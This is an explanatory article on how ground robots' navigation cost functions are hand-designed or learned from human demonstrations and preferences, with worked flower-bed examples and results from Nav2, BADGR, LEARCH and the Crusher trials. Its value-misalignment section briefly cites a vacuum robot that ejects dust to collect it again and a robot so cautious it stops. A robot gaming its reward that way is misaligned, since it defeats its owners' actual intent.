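# Value alignment in robot navigation: cost functions learned from human preferences

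## What does a navigating robot minimise, and when does that match what people want?

Value alignment in robot navigation is the problem of making a ground robot, on wheels or legs, travel the way the people around it intend and prefer. The robot finds its own way, for example along a sidewalk, across a campus or over open country. It picks its path by minimising a cost function, a rule that gives each place or path a number, with lower being better. (Some researchers use a reward function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) For a long time engineers wrote these rules by hand. But a robot can minimise its cost function perfectly and still do something nobody wanted, so since the 2000s researchers have also tried to learn the rules from people.

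### From sensors to motion

Nav2, the open-source navigation software for robots that run the ROS 2 robotics framework, is a typical example. A laser scanner, depth camera or sonar measures the distance to nearby surfaces, while a positioning system estimates where the robot is. Software writes these readings into a cost map, which Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes as a regular two-dimensional grid in which each cell holds a cost. A planner then searches the grid for a path to the goal, normally the one with the lowest total cost. A controller works out the next stretch of motion along that path, often by projecting the robot's motion a short way forward and checking the result against a smaller, local map. The robot moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats. If the robot gets stuck, it may clear suspect obstacles from its map, back up or spin in place. If all of that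 fails, it can call a human operator.

According to Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, the default grid has 10 cm cells, updates five times a second, and combines three layers of information. The static layer holds an existing map of the site, the obstacle layer marks what the sensors detect, and the inflation layer spreads cost outward from obstacles so that the robot keeps a margin. None of these layers records what the ground is made of or what people use it for. Designers can add layers that do, and they can draw keep-out zones on the map by hand, but there are no such zones by default.

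### The cost of a path

The total that the planner minimises is a sum over the cells that the path crosses. Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, a dissertation on robots that move around people, writes it as

cost of path = sum over its cells of (cell cost + P)

where P is a constant charge for every step. Without P, free ground would cost nothing, and the planner would accept a route of any length to avoid one slightly costly cell. With P, every route trades length against the quality of the ground.

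The Smac Planner, which is Nav2's standard planner, puts the same trade into a single expression. For a step of length d into a cell with cost k, Macenski, Booker and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning for Mobile and Surface Robotics*, charge

step cost = d × (1 + α × k / k_max)

where k_max is the highest value in the map and α is a weight that the designer sets. Higher values of α buy more avoidance of costly ground at the price of longer paths. In their tests α was 2, so a metre of the costliest ground counted as three metres of free ground.

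Both sums assume a path that reaches the goal. A robot that plans only a few metres ahead has to compare short paths that all stop early, and it needs a second term for progress. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, which presents a system for navigating cities without detailed maps, give the objective as

distance from the end of the path to the goal + λ × cost of the path

with λ as the relative weight. In practice their robot compares 31 curved arcs that fan out in front of it. Zhang and colleagues score 30 points along each arc against the cost map, add a charge for the distance between the arc's end and a subgoal at the edge of a 6 m circle, and send the robot along the cheapest arc. They give the goal term a tenth of the weight of the map's costs. A much larger share would pull the robot across bad ground towards its target, and with a very small one it would have little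 reason to leave good ground.

The cost of a path is therefore, in general, the sum of its cell costs plus a goal term, which is zero for any path that ends at the goal. Searching for the lowest-cost path is a mature technique, and most of the difficulty is in setting the cell costs.

### Value misalignment

Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, uses the term value misalignment for cases in which a robot's internal objective leads to behaviour that does not match people's intentions and preferences. The objective an engineer writes down is a proxy for the intended one and may leave part of it out. In Karnan's example from outside navigation, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust might begin to eject dust in order to collect it again.

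Karnan gives three navigation examples. A robot told to reach an outdoor goal without collisions may trample a flower bed. A robot told to avoid collisions among pedestrians may cut through a group or pass dangerously close to someone. A robot may also become so cautious that it stops entirely. In the first two cases, the objective lacks a term to penalise the behaviour, and an obstacle detector classifies both soft soil and the gap between two people in conversation as free space. The third can arise when a term is weighted too heavily. Karnan uses these cases as illustrations and does not measure how often they occur, but notes that public safety concerns have already led to robots being banned from roads and sidewalks.

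Karnan says hand-designed costs work well in factories and warehouses, where the site is fully mapped, the layout suits robots and few people are around. Macenski and colleagues ran their planner in a warehouse of 33,600 square metres and obtained sensible paths in both the main thoroughfares and confined aisles. In such a building, much of what the owner wants is a short path that stays clear of the shelving, and the owner can mark the remaining preferences on the map as preferred lanes or speed limits. Because these wishes are simple, a hand-designed cost can match them closely. Karnan says such costs run into trouble in places without maps, on off-road terrain and among people.

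To say what a proxy leaves out, it helps to divide the cost of a path by subject. Zhang and colleagues write it as

cost of path = σ(geometric cost, semantic cost, social cost)

where σ is some function, possibly a complicated one, that combines the parts. Geometric cost comes from shape alone: obstacles, slope, step height, roughness. Semantic cost depends on what a thing is, so that grass and concrete can differ even when both are flat, and a marked crosswalk can differ from the asphalt beside it. Social cost depends on the people present and on how close the robot comes to them. The default Nav2 layers cover only part of the geometric term.

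Zhang and colleagues also assume that the operator has a true but unwritten cost function, which often depends on the robot's body, the surroundings and the task. They add that the full set of relevant factors is in general unknown. An engineer listing everything that matters to people on a city street could not tell when the list was complete.

### A flower bed in numbers

Suppose a robot has to cross a courtyard. The direct route crosses 6 m of pavement and 4 m of flower bed, while a 14 m detour is all pavement. Let a metre of pavement cost 1 and a metre of flower bed cost c. Both routes end at the goal, so the goal term doesn't affect the choice. The direct route costs 6 + 4c and the detour costs 14, so the planner takes the direct route whenever c is below 2.

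In a purely geometric map, the bed is the same as any other flat ground, so c = 1. The direct route then has a total cost of 10, and the robot drives through the flowers. The sensors measured the ground correctly and the planner found the lowest-cost path, but the robot's objective lacks a term that the gardener's includes.

An engineer who notices the damage might raise c to 3. The direct route now costs 18, so the robot goes around. In a second courtyard, with the same bed but a detour of 30 m, the direct route still costs 18, so the robot tramples the flowers again. It would avoid the bed there only if c were above 6.

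| Cost of bed per metre (c) | Cost of direct route | Choice when the detour is 14 m | Choice when the detour is 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | through the bed | through the bed |
| 3 | 18 | around | through the bed |
| 7 | 34 | around | around |

In general, the robot goes around only if c exceeds (detour length − pavement on the direct route) ÷ width of the bed, so the threshold varies from site to site. If a strip of flowers is only 1 m wide, with 9 m of pavement on the direct route and the same 14 m detour, then at c = 3 the direct route has a cost of 12 and the detour 14. The robot that went around the wide bed therefore drives across the narrow one. A gardener may mind damage to both equally, and no single cost per metre expresses that preference.

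The planner's settings can prevent it from choosing the right route. Under the Smac formula with α = 2, no cell can cost more than 3 per metre, so the direct route never costs more than 18, and no value in the flower-bed cells will make the robot take the 30 m detour. The designer would have to raise α above 5, which would also increase the weight of every other cost in the map, including the margins around walls.

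A keep-out zone avoids this arithmetic by making the bed impassable. But if someone leaves a bicycle across the only paved route, the planner finds no path and the robot stops, as in Karnan's third example. Whether the robot should wait or cross the edge of the bed depends on how urgent the errand is, which the grid doesn't encode.

Around people the thresholds are harder to predict, because designers often use a cost that falls with distance from the person instead of one flat value. Lu analysed a common choice, a bell-shaped hill of cost, and found sudden jumps in the resulting paths. In one case, raising the step charge P from 55 to 56 moved the lowest-cost path from well outside the hill to a straight line through its centre, and no value of P gave a path in between. Making the hill higher does not reliably fix this. With a PR2 research robot planning around a live person, Lu kept P at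 3 and raised the peak of the hill from 3 to 60 and then to 235. The path first moved away from the person and then, at the highest setting, came back almost as close as it could. According to Lu, past a certain point a longer detour adds more cost than it avoids. Any cost that discourages a robot from entering an area without forbidding it creates this trade-off with path length, and Lu complains that researchers too often publish only the values that worked and omit nearby values that fail badly.

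Between thresholds, though, the exact value of c hardly matters. In the first courtyard, any c above 2 gives the same route. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found the same pattern in a simulated driving task. They define a path's cost as a weighted sum of its features, where the weights represent a user's preferences. When they drew 3,000 sets of weights at random, the errors in the weights spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. A robot's cost function can therefore differ from a person's, as long as it ranks the person's preferred path first in each scene the robot meets. That is easy to arrange in one courtyard but much harder across a city.

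### Feedback from people, and measures of success

Researchers who want better numbers than an engineer's guess can ask people for several kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a recorded path that a person drove, drew or walked as an example of good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer a cost function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal or likely. A preference comparison is a person's judgement that one option, such as a path or a patch of terrain, is better than another. An intervention occurs when a human supervisor takes over from the robot or corrects it.

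In the courtyard, these kinds of feedback carry different amounts of information. If a person walks the 14 m detour to avoid the flowers, we can infer that c is above 2. If a person prefers the 30 m detour to the direct route, we can infer that c is above 6. If a supervisor grabs the controls at the edge of the bed, we learn that the robot was about to do something wrong, but not what.

Three measures of success recur in this field. One is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either of two paths to the nearest point on the other. Karnan uses it to compare a robot's path with a person's. Suppose a person avoids a flower bed by stepping 2 m to the left of the direct line, walking 10 m along the pavement and stepping back. A robot that drives straight through the flowers scores 2 m, while one that makes the mirror-image detour on the right, also on pavement, scores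 4 m. The Hausdorff distance measures how far the robot strays from one particular human path, so it can penalise a different path that the person would have liked just as well.

Wilde and colleagues define regret as the cost of the robot's path divided by the cost of the best available path, with both costs computed from the user's weights. A regret of 1 means the robot could not have done better. If the gardener's value for c is 5, driving through the bed in the first courtyard costs 26 and the detour costs 14, so driving through it has a regret of about 1.9. Regret is closer to what people care about than the Hausdorff distance is, but computing it requires the user's weights, which can't be observed directly in a real person. Wilde and colleagues could compute it because they simulated their users.

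The intervention rate is the number of times an operator has to step in over a given distance, which Zhang and colleagues set at 100 m. Their operators took over when the robot strayed from general preferences, for example by leaving the sidewalk or ignoring crosswalk markings. The count excluded overrides made to yield to vehicle traffic. The rate can be measured on real streets without a model of anyone's cost function, but it depends on the operator, since a patient supervisor and a nervous one will record different numbers for the same drive.

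## Why is a map of obstacles and slopes not enough outdoors?

Robots built for open country usually need a richer map than Nav2's default one. They compute costs from the shape of the ground to estimate traversability, which is how well a given robot can physically cross a patch of ground. Such a map can keep a robot from tipping over or falling into a ditch, but the robot in the courtyard would still drive through the flower bed, because traversability doesn't account for where people want it to go.

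### Costs from shape

The usual starting point is an elevation map, which *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes as a regular grid in which each cell stores a height and a variance. Software then examines a small window of ground around each cell. Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026), in *ProTrav*, fit a plane to the points in the window and compute three features. Slope is the angle between the plane and the horizontal. Roughness is the root-mean-square distance of the points from the plane. Step height is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points. They divide each feature by a limit that depends on the robot's build, and add up the results:

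g = w₁ × slope / slope limit + w₂ × roughness / roughness limit + w₃ × step height / step limit

The three weights add up to 1. A second formula turns the score g into a cost between 0 and 2:

cost = 2g³ / (1 + g³)

A patch at half of every limit has a score of 0.5 and a cost of 0.22, while a patch at all three limits has a cost of 1. Cubing the score keeps the cost of small bumps low, and the ceiling of 2 stops a single extreme reading from dominating the map.

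Other systems use hard cut-offs. *STEP* (2023) describes a system from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, that rules out any cell whose height differs too much from its neighbour's. Detecting a 10 cm step from 100 m away would require an angular accuracy better than 0.06 degrees, so the system varies the cut-off with distance to avoid false alarms.

Inflation then adds a margin around each obstacle. In Nav2's code, the margin starts at the robot's inscribed radius, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline. Any cell closer to an obstacle than that gets a collision-level cost. Farther out, the cost shrinks by a factor of

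exp(−k × (distance to obstacle − inscribed radius))

Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* lists a default k of 10 per metre and a default cut-off 0.55 m from the obstacle. With these settings, the cost falls within 10 cm of the inscribed radius to 37% of its starting value, and within 30 cm to 5%.

### Where geometry works

Geometric costs suit mapped warehouses, as Macenski and colleagues found. They also suit bare ground, where shape largely determines whether a robot tips over or gets stuck. Hidden drops are partly a geometric problem too. A lidar, or laser scanner, gets few readings from below the edge of a cliff, and a map that fills the gap with one best estimate tends to smooth the edge into flat ground. Zuo and colleagues generate many surfaces that fit the readings, compute the cost on each, and use the average plus 1.645 standard deviations as the final cost. On each of two simulated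 routes beside a cliff, their robot reached the goal in 9 out of 10 trials. With the same controller and a single estimated surface, it succeeded in 2 out of 10 trials on one route and none on the other.

None of this requires recorded driving or human labels. An engineer can also inspect the map and, if the robot avoids a slope, look up the limit responsible. *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Off-road Environments* (Dashora, Shin et al., 2021) adds that geometric methods generalise well to new places. For example, a robot can detect an unfamiliar type of wall as an obstacle because it is still a vertical surface.

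A hand-designed geometric map may need different weights at different sites. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) tuned such a map separately for each test site and found that the best weights differed. The tuned map still did well. They compared planned routes with 356 human drives, averaging 412 m in length, by measuring the largest gap between the two paths when both were followed in order from start to finish. This gap averaged 68 m for the tuned geometric map, 61 m for their own learned map, and 78 m or more for each of the other three maps they tested.

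### Grass as a wall, mud as a floor

Tall grass is the classic case in which a map of obstacles and slopes fails. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) tested a robot that drove towards a goal while avoiding everything its lidar detected. In a field of tall grass, it classified the grass as obstacles, turned a full circle without finding a gap, and gave up. Elsewhere, it made a detour to avoid a few strands of grass.

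An engineer could set the map to ignore anything below a certain height. But according to Dashora and colleagues, the robot may then get stuck on small rocks, which this rule also removes. The lidar measures an object's height, but the robot needs information about its stiffness.

The opposite error is to treat ground as drivable because it has a good shape. In an urban area with paved paths, Kahn and colleagues' lidar-guided robot reached its goal in all 25 runs but drove over bumpy grass on the way. Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026) note in *DGT-Map* that grass and mud are hard to tell apart using geometric features. In one of Zuo and colleagues' field trials, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil, and the planner routed it up the mound because the ramp had a better shape than the mound's side. A supervisor stopped the robot because loose soil gives little grip. Changing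 the slope limit would not have solved this, because the same robot had to drive down a firm ramp elsewhere on the site.

### Letting the robot label the ground

Self-supervised traversability learning adds physical information that a map of obstacles and slopes lacks. As the robot drives, it records how each stretch of ground affects it, for example through vibration, wheel slip, lost speed or collisions. Software pairs these measurements with camera images of the same ground, and a neural network learns to predict the measurements from the images. The robot can then estimate the cost of ground it hasn't reached yet.

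In BADGR, an influential early example, Kahn and colleagues let a 17 kg wheeled robot drive itself semi-randomly for 42 hours, 34 in urban terrain and 8 off-road. Software labelled each moment with the robot's position, whether it had collided and whether the ground was bumpy, meaning that the robot's body was rotating faster than a set threshold. Off-road, the software identified collisions from a sudden drop in motion, because with lidar it would have counted grass as a collision. A neural network then learned to predict all three labels from a camera image and a planned sequence of speed and steering commands.

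To choose a route, the planner samples many command sequences and favours those with a low total of

predicted collision + α₁ × angle away from the goal + α₂ × predicted bumpiness

where the user sets α₁ and α₂. In the urban test, BADGR matched the lidar-guided robot's 25 successes in 25 runs, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 compared with 13.3. Off-road, it crossed tall grass and reached the goal 1.2 times faster on average. In an unfamiliar area it collided on every trial, but after three more hours of driving and retraining there, it succeeded every time.

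When Kahn and colleagues removed the bumpiness term, average bumpiness rose to 15.0, worse than with lidar alone. The robot had learned which ground was bumpy, but the people who set α₂ decided that it should avoid bumps.

Later systems tie the label more closely to the robot and the situation. A truck may be able to descend a slope that it can't climb, and a jeep may clear a ridge that traps a long van, so DGT-Map stores a separate cost for each vehicle and each of eight directions of travel. If f is the fraction of the commanded distance that the vehicle failed to cover, the cost is

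1 − exp(−4.5f²)

A vehicle that covers two-thirds of the commanded distance gets a cost of 0.39, and one that doesn't move gets 0.99. Singh and colleagues collected 52,000 patches of ground from drives by four simulated vehicles and trained the network on 70% of them.

On a hill with a short, steep route and a long, gentle one, a truck using DGT-Map reached its goal in 80% of 20 trials. With costs averaged over all directions, the rate fell to 50% because the truck tried to climb the steep route. A rule based on slope in the direction of travel also achieved 80%, so learning gave no advantage on this hill. On a sharp ridge, DGT-Map got a van to its goal in 94% of 50 trials, compared with 52% for the slope rule. The study took place entirely in simulation. Because it did not isolate the contribution of colour images, the ridge result shows an advantage over slope alone, not over geometry in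 general.

The smoothest route, the one with the best grip and the one that uses the least energy can all be different, so someone has to choose between them. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) worked with two real robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Husky, on 11 kinds of terrain. They combined readings from the motors, joints and inertial sensors into one score, which measures how closely the readings resemble those from five minutes on a smooth reference surface. In one test area, they used motor current to estimate the effort of Spot's routes. Routes planned with the combined score had an average effort of 3.3, compared with 6.2 for a score based on traction, 6.5 for vibration and 8.0 for raw motor torque, which is noisy over short periods. Vibration and traction correlated poorly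 with energy use.

The two robots' maps also differed. Husky rolled over low branches in a forest with little effort, while Spot's legs got stuck. Where a gravel path curved around the trees, Husky's map favoured a shortcut through the forest and Spot's favoured the gravel.

### Adding learned costs to geometric ones

A learned cost can fail on objects that were absent from its training data, and geometry often covers that gap. Dashora and colleagues simply add the two:

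total cost = goal term + (1 − φ) × learned cost + φ × geometric cost

Here φ ranges from 0, which uses only the learned cost, to 1, which uses only geometry. To learn the cost, the researchers drove a simulated robot at random, discarded every sequence that ended in a collision, and trained a model on more than 200,000 of the remaining examples. The model estimates how probable a path is, given the camera view and the robot's recent motion. The learned cost is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a path unlike any safe one in the data has a high cost.

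The best value of φ was 0.75. Over 300 trials in each of two simulated areas, the hybrid's success rate exceeded the next-best method's by more than 10% in the familiar area and by more than 80% in the area with new obstacles. In the illustrated example, the learned cost keeps the robot away from shrubs it can't cross but leads it into an unfamiliar wall. The geometric map detects the wall but is wrong about the shrubs, and the hybrid keeps the robot away from both.

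A newer method, described in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026), combines learned costs with geometry. It starts with costs learned from an off-road vehicle's own driving and extends them across a satellite image by giving similar values to ground that looks similar. Because cliffs don't always show up in satellite images, it also uses elevation data to mark steep slopes as lethal, whatever the learned cost.

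### Traversability is not preference

These hybrids give a better estimate of what a robot can cross. But if a flower bed and a strip of bare earth produce the same vibration, slip and speed, they get the same label. A network that predicts the label accurately will then give both the same cost, however much data it has. The flowers are visible in the camera image, but the network isn't trained to give them a higher cost.

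Kahn and colleagues state two assumptions behind their method. The robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure, and experiencing those events, even collisions, must be acceptable. The flower bed meets neither assumption, because the sensors don't register the harm to the gardener and the robot would have to drive over the flowers to get a label.

A soft garden bed might get a higher cost because it slows the robot down, but that cost would reflect the robot's effort, not the damage to the bed. *FLINT* (2026) points out that a robot able to crush brush will label it as traversable. If the brush is somebody's hedge, a stronger robot will give it a lower cost while doing it more damage.

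Physical labels are still useful in practice because they are easy to collect in large numbers and often agree with what people want. BADGR kept to concrete paths without being told to, because concrete is smoother than grass. People tend to pave the routes they want others to use, so a robot that favours smooth ground will often go where people want it to. Learning from physical labels also suits places where hardly anyone would object to the robot's route. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) applies the approach to hundreds of Martian days of rover driving, where labelling the terrain by hand would be impractical.

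Still, the agreement depends on how people have laid out the site. Kahn and colleagues observe that tall grass gives a smoother ride than gravel, so a robot that minimises bumpiness could leave a gravel path to drive through the meadow beside it. Some systems therefore take the missing information from people. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning. STERLING, a system that also learns from the robot's own sensors, relies on human preferences for its final scores.

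Viswanath and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much information about people adds to geometry. They compared 73 pairs of passable routes with the same endpoints, where vehicles used one route often and the other rarely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on recorded drives and geometric cues scored the busy routes 0.124 higher on average. When they also trained it to give high scores to mapped roads, trails and previously driven ground, the difference grew to 0.200. The busy routes rose from 0.905 to 0.980, while the rarely used ones stayed at about 0.78. Geometry thus accounted for much of the difference, and evidence of where people go increased it by more than half. But they caution that people's routes reflect habit and familiarity as well as terrain.

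## Can a cost function be recovered from the way people drive?

Most people find it easier to show a robot a good route than to assign numerical costs to terrain. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, note that people drive well off-road but struggle to explain the preferences behind their driving. They add that a robot relying on traversability alone would never accept a slight risk to avoid a long detour.

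Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for costs that make the robot's planner reproduce a driver's route, so the driver doesn't have to explain it. Control theorists have studied such inverse problems since the 1960s, but researchers didn't apply them to outdoor robots until the 2000s.

A simpler approach is to copy the driver's actions without any cost function. In 1989, the ALVINN system used a neural network to predict a steering angle from an image of the road. This works less well when the goal is far away. In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich trained a classifier to predict the next step of a route across a map. It was typically right 70–85% of the time, but its routes matched the person's poorly because a few wrong steps can ruin a long route. With a learned cost function, a planner still computes the whole route.

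### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues describe each cell of the map by a list of features, such as its colour, its slope or the presence of vegetation. The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, so the cost of a path is

cost of path = w · F(path)

where w is the list of weights and F(path) adds up the features of all the cells on the path. The algorithm looks for weights that satisfy

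w · F(demonstration) ≤ w · F(alternative) − L(alternative)

for every alternative path with the same start and goal. L is a loss that measures how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells that the person did not visit.

The loss provides the margin in the method's name. It requires the demonstration to have a slightly lower cost than a similar path and a much lower cost than a very different one. Without the loss, the algorithm could set every weight to zero, which would give every path the same cost as the demonstration. The algorithm also penalises large weights, because otherwise it could meet any margin by scaling up all the costs.

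There are far too many alternatives to check one by one, but if the demonstration satisfies the condition for the path with the lowest value of w · F − L, it satisfies it for all of them. An ordinary planner can find that path once the loss has been subtracted from the cost map. During training, this subtraction lowers the cost of ground away from the demonstration, so the demonstrated path has to have the lowest cost despite that disadvantage.

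Since people don't drive perfectly, the algorithm allows violations and minimises their size. For one demonstration, the objective is

w · F(demonstration) − min[w · F(path) − L(path)] + (λ/2) × |w|²

where the minimum covers all paths and λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours small weights. The objective is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. Each step of the search changes the weights by comparing two sets of feature counts:

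new w = w + η × (F(planned path) − F(demonstration) − λw)

where η is the step size. If the planned path has more of some feature than the person's path, that feature becomes more expensive. If it has less, the feature becomes cheaper.

The flower bed example shows how this works if we leave out the margin and the λ term. The features are metres of pavement and metres of flower bed, and both weights start at 1. The person takes the detour, which has feature counts of (14, 0). The planner takes the direct route, which has counts of (6, 4), because it costs 10 and the detour costs 14. The planned counts minus the demonstrated counts are (−8, 4), so with a step size of 0.1 the weights become (0.2, 1.4). The detour now costs 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the direct route costs 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.4 = 6.8, so the planner switches to the detour.

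The learned cost of a metre of flower bed is now seven times that of a metre of pavement, although the demonstration implied only that the ratio is above 2. In the second courtyard, the robot would take the 30 m detour around the bed, which has a total cost of 6.0, compared with 6.8 for driving through. With a step size of 0.06, the ratio would be about 2.4 and the robot would drive through that bed. Nobody has demonstrated a route in the second courtyard, so the robot's choice there depends on the step size. Demonstrations in more courtyards would narrow the range of possible ratios.

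If the margin required another identical step, the weight of pavement would fall to −0.6, and the robot could lower its total cost by driving back and forth on it. Standard planners need positive costs, so the algorithm moves any weights that violate this back into the permitted range.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on satellite images, using features based on five colour classes. They trained the algorithm once on a single example path that followed a road, and once on a single path that kept to the trees. On a part of the map that the algorithm had not seen, the planner followed the road after the first example and stayed among the trees after the second. The ground was the same both times, so no measurement of slope or vibration could have produced both behaviours.

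They also compared the method with direct labelling of costs, using laser data collected from a helicopter. The trainer who marked regions as low, medium or high cost knew how the planner worked and had seen the maps the algorithm learned. The resulting cost map looked right, but its routes matched the demonstrations much less closely than the learned map's routes did. A map can rank terrain plausibly and still get the ratios between costs wrong.

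### Beyond weighted sums

A weighted sum can't express every preference. Off-road, for instance, an object's height matters a great deal if the object is solid and much less if it is grass. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes a family of algorithms called LEARCH that allow more complicated cost functions.

LEARCH starts with a simple cost map and plans a path. It labels the ground on the planned path +1, meaning that the cost should rise, and the ground on the demonstrated path −1. If both paths cross the same kind of ground, only the difference in the number of visits counts. The algorithm then fits a simple model R, such as a small decision tree, which predicts these labels from the features. It updates the cost of every cell on the map with

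new cost = old cost × exp(η × R(features))

and plans again. The final cost function combines many such models, so it can represent conditions that a weighted sum can't. Multiplying by an exponential also keeps every cost above zero. In the courtyard, with η = 0.5 and a model that fits the labels exactly, pavement would fall from 1 to 0.61 per metre and flower bed would rise to 1.65. The detour would then cost 8.5 and the direct route 10.2.

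Some earlier systems treated ground that a person drove over as good and the ground beside it as bad. But a driver who keeps to the left of a wide field isn't rejecting the right-hand side. LEARCH raises costs only where its own planner would otherwise have gone. It lowers costs along the demonstrated path only until that path has the lowest total cost, so the path can still include a high-cost stretch that the driver had no good way to avoid.

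### Drivers who are only roughly consistent

Maximum margin planning looks for a single cost function that makes the demonstration clearly better than everything else. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, there is often no such function, because the driver made mistakes or the map lacks something that influenced the route. They instead assign a probability to every path:

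probability of path = exp(−cost of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Many probability distributions would match the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

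If the two courtyard routes are the only ones, then with the original weights of (1, 1) the detour costs 4 more than the direct route and has a probability of 1.8%. With weights of (0.2, 1.4), the detour costs 4 less and has a probability of 98.2%.

The learning step resembles that of maximum margin planning, but it compares the demonstration with a probability-weighted average over all paths instead of with a single planned path. This lets the method handle mixed behaviour. If a person takes the detour on eight days out of ten and cuts across the bed on the other two, no cost function makes both routes strictly the best. The maximum entropy method learns a cost difference of about 1.4 between the two routes, which gives the detour a probability of 80%.

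Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on routes they recorded from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the roads by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The improvements were statistically significant, although travel time alone accounted for most of the match. Taxi drivers also choose among existing roads, which is an easier problem than choosing a line across open ground.

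In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. In each round of training, the network converts the features of every cell into a reward. From these rewards, a solver calculates how likely each move is and how often a traveller is expected to visit each cell. Subtracting these expected visits from the person's actual visits gives an error for every cell. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, then adjusts the network to raise the reward where the person went more often than expected and lower it where the person went less often.

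The network can also use information about a cell's surroundings and learn its own features from raw input instead of relying on ones an engineer designed. The 2015 paper tested the network on small artificial problems, using simulated demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It performed about as well as the best existing methods on a standard benchmark, and better than them on one where the true reward depended on complex combinations of features. *Watch This* (2016) then addressed how to learn cost functions for path planning in cities.

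### The Crusher trials

Long before these networks, Silver and colleagues tested LEARCH on Crusher, a large off-road vehicle. Crusher could handle steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation, which made its costs hard to set. For example, engineers had to decide how far it should push through vegetation to avoid a small ditch. Ratliff and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, LEARCH's robot projects in this period were the first practical uses of inverse optimal control in robotics.

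Crusher used two kinds of map. One came from satellite and aerial data and covered the whole test area. For this map, experts drew example routes on the images. The older approach was to classify the terrain in the images and choose a cost for each class by hand.

Silver and colleagues timed both approaches on a site of 2 square kilometres. An expert spent 40 minutes on the classification and 20 minutes tuning the costs, compared with 12 minutes drawing example paths. They also measured validation loss, which runs from 0 to 1 and increases as planned routes stray from human routes not used in training. The loss was 0.43 for the learned map and 0.56 for the engineered one. When they used the example paths just to set costs for the existing terrain classes, the loss was 0.52. Better tuning therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from image details that the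 classes left out.

The learned maps also helped in driving tests. Crusher drove each of two courses twice, once with each kind of map. With the learned map, it travelled slightly farther but incurred 23% less cost on one course and 15% less on the other. These costs came from the vehicle's onboard sensors and a hand-engineered cost function rather than from the learned map. Crusher drove more than 600 km with learned maps in tests that its sponsor monitored.

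The other map came from onboard cameras and lidar and changed constantly as the vehicle moved. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of its cost function and more than 300 to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. They learned a replacement from about 3 km of driving by three operators, collected in a few hours over several months. Such a short drive can be enough because every metre also shows which nearby ground the driver chose not to cross. They count hundreds of thousands of examples of ground to cross and millions of ground to avoid. They stored the raw sensor data, so when the perception software changed, they could recompute the features and relearn the costs without new driving.

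### The same drives with a different planner

Crusher planned its motion in two stages. A global planner searched for a route to the goal, ignoring how tightly the vehicle could turn. A local planner compared a limited set of short motions the vehicle could perform, and relied on the global plan for the rest of the route. Silver and colleagues learned one cost function using the global planner alone and another using the local planner, which steered the vehicle. They also tried a third version, described below. Each system then completed 295 trials between waypoints, for a total of more than 150 km.

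| Cost function | Safety stops per trial | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Average motor current (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered by hand | 0.027 | 3.24 | 7.53 |
| Learned with the global planner | 0.054 | 3.34 | 7.11 |
| Learned with the local planner | 0.034 | 3.28 | 7.35 |
| Learned with the local planner and adjusted examples | 0.030 | 3.39 | 7.02 |

The cost function learned with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops, from about 8 in 295 trials to about 16. This increase was statistically significant, but the smaller increases for the other two learned systems were not. A planner that can turn freely needs only a moderate cost on an obstacle to find a way around it. The local planner may have to choose between driving at the obstacle and swerving widely, and a moderate cost is too low to make it swerve.

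Reproducing the same driver preferences had required different costs. A learned cost function is therefore reliable only with the planner used to learn it, so an engineer who replaces the planner should expect to relearn the costs. LEARCH also has to match small details of the planner. If a planner assigns a higher cost to crossing a cell diagonally, LEARCH has to count a diagonal crossing as √2 visits. If the planner also adds costs for cells near the robot, as an inflation layer does, LEARCH has to give those cells a share of the visits too.

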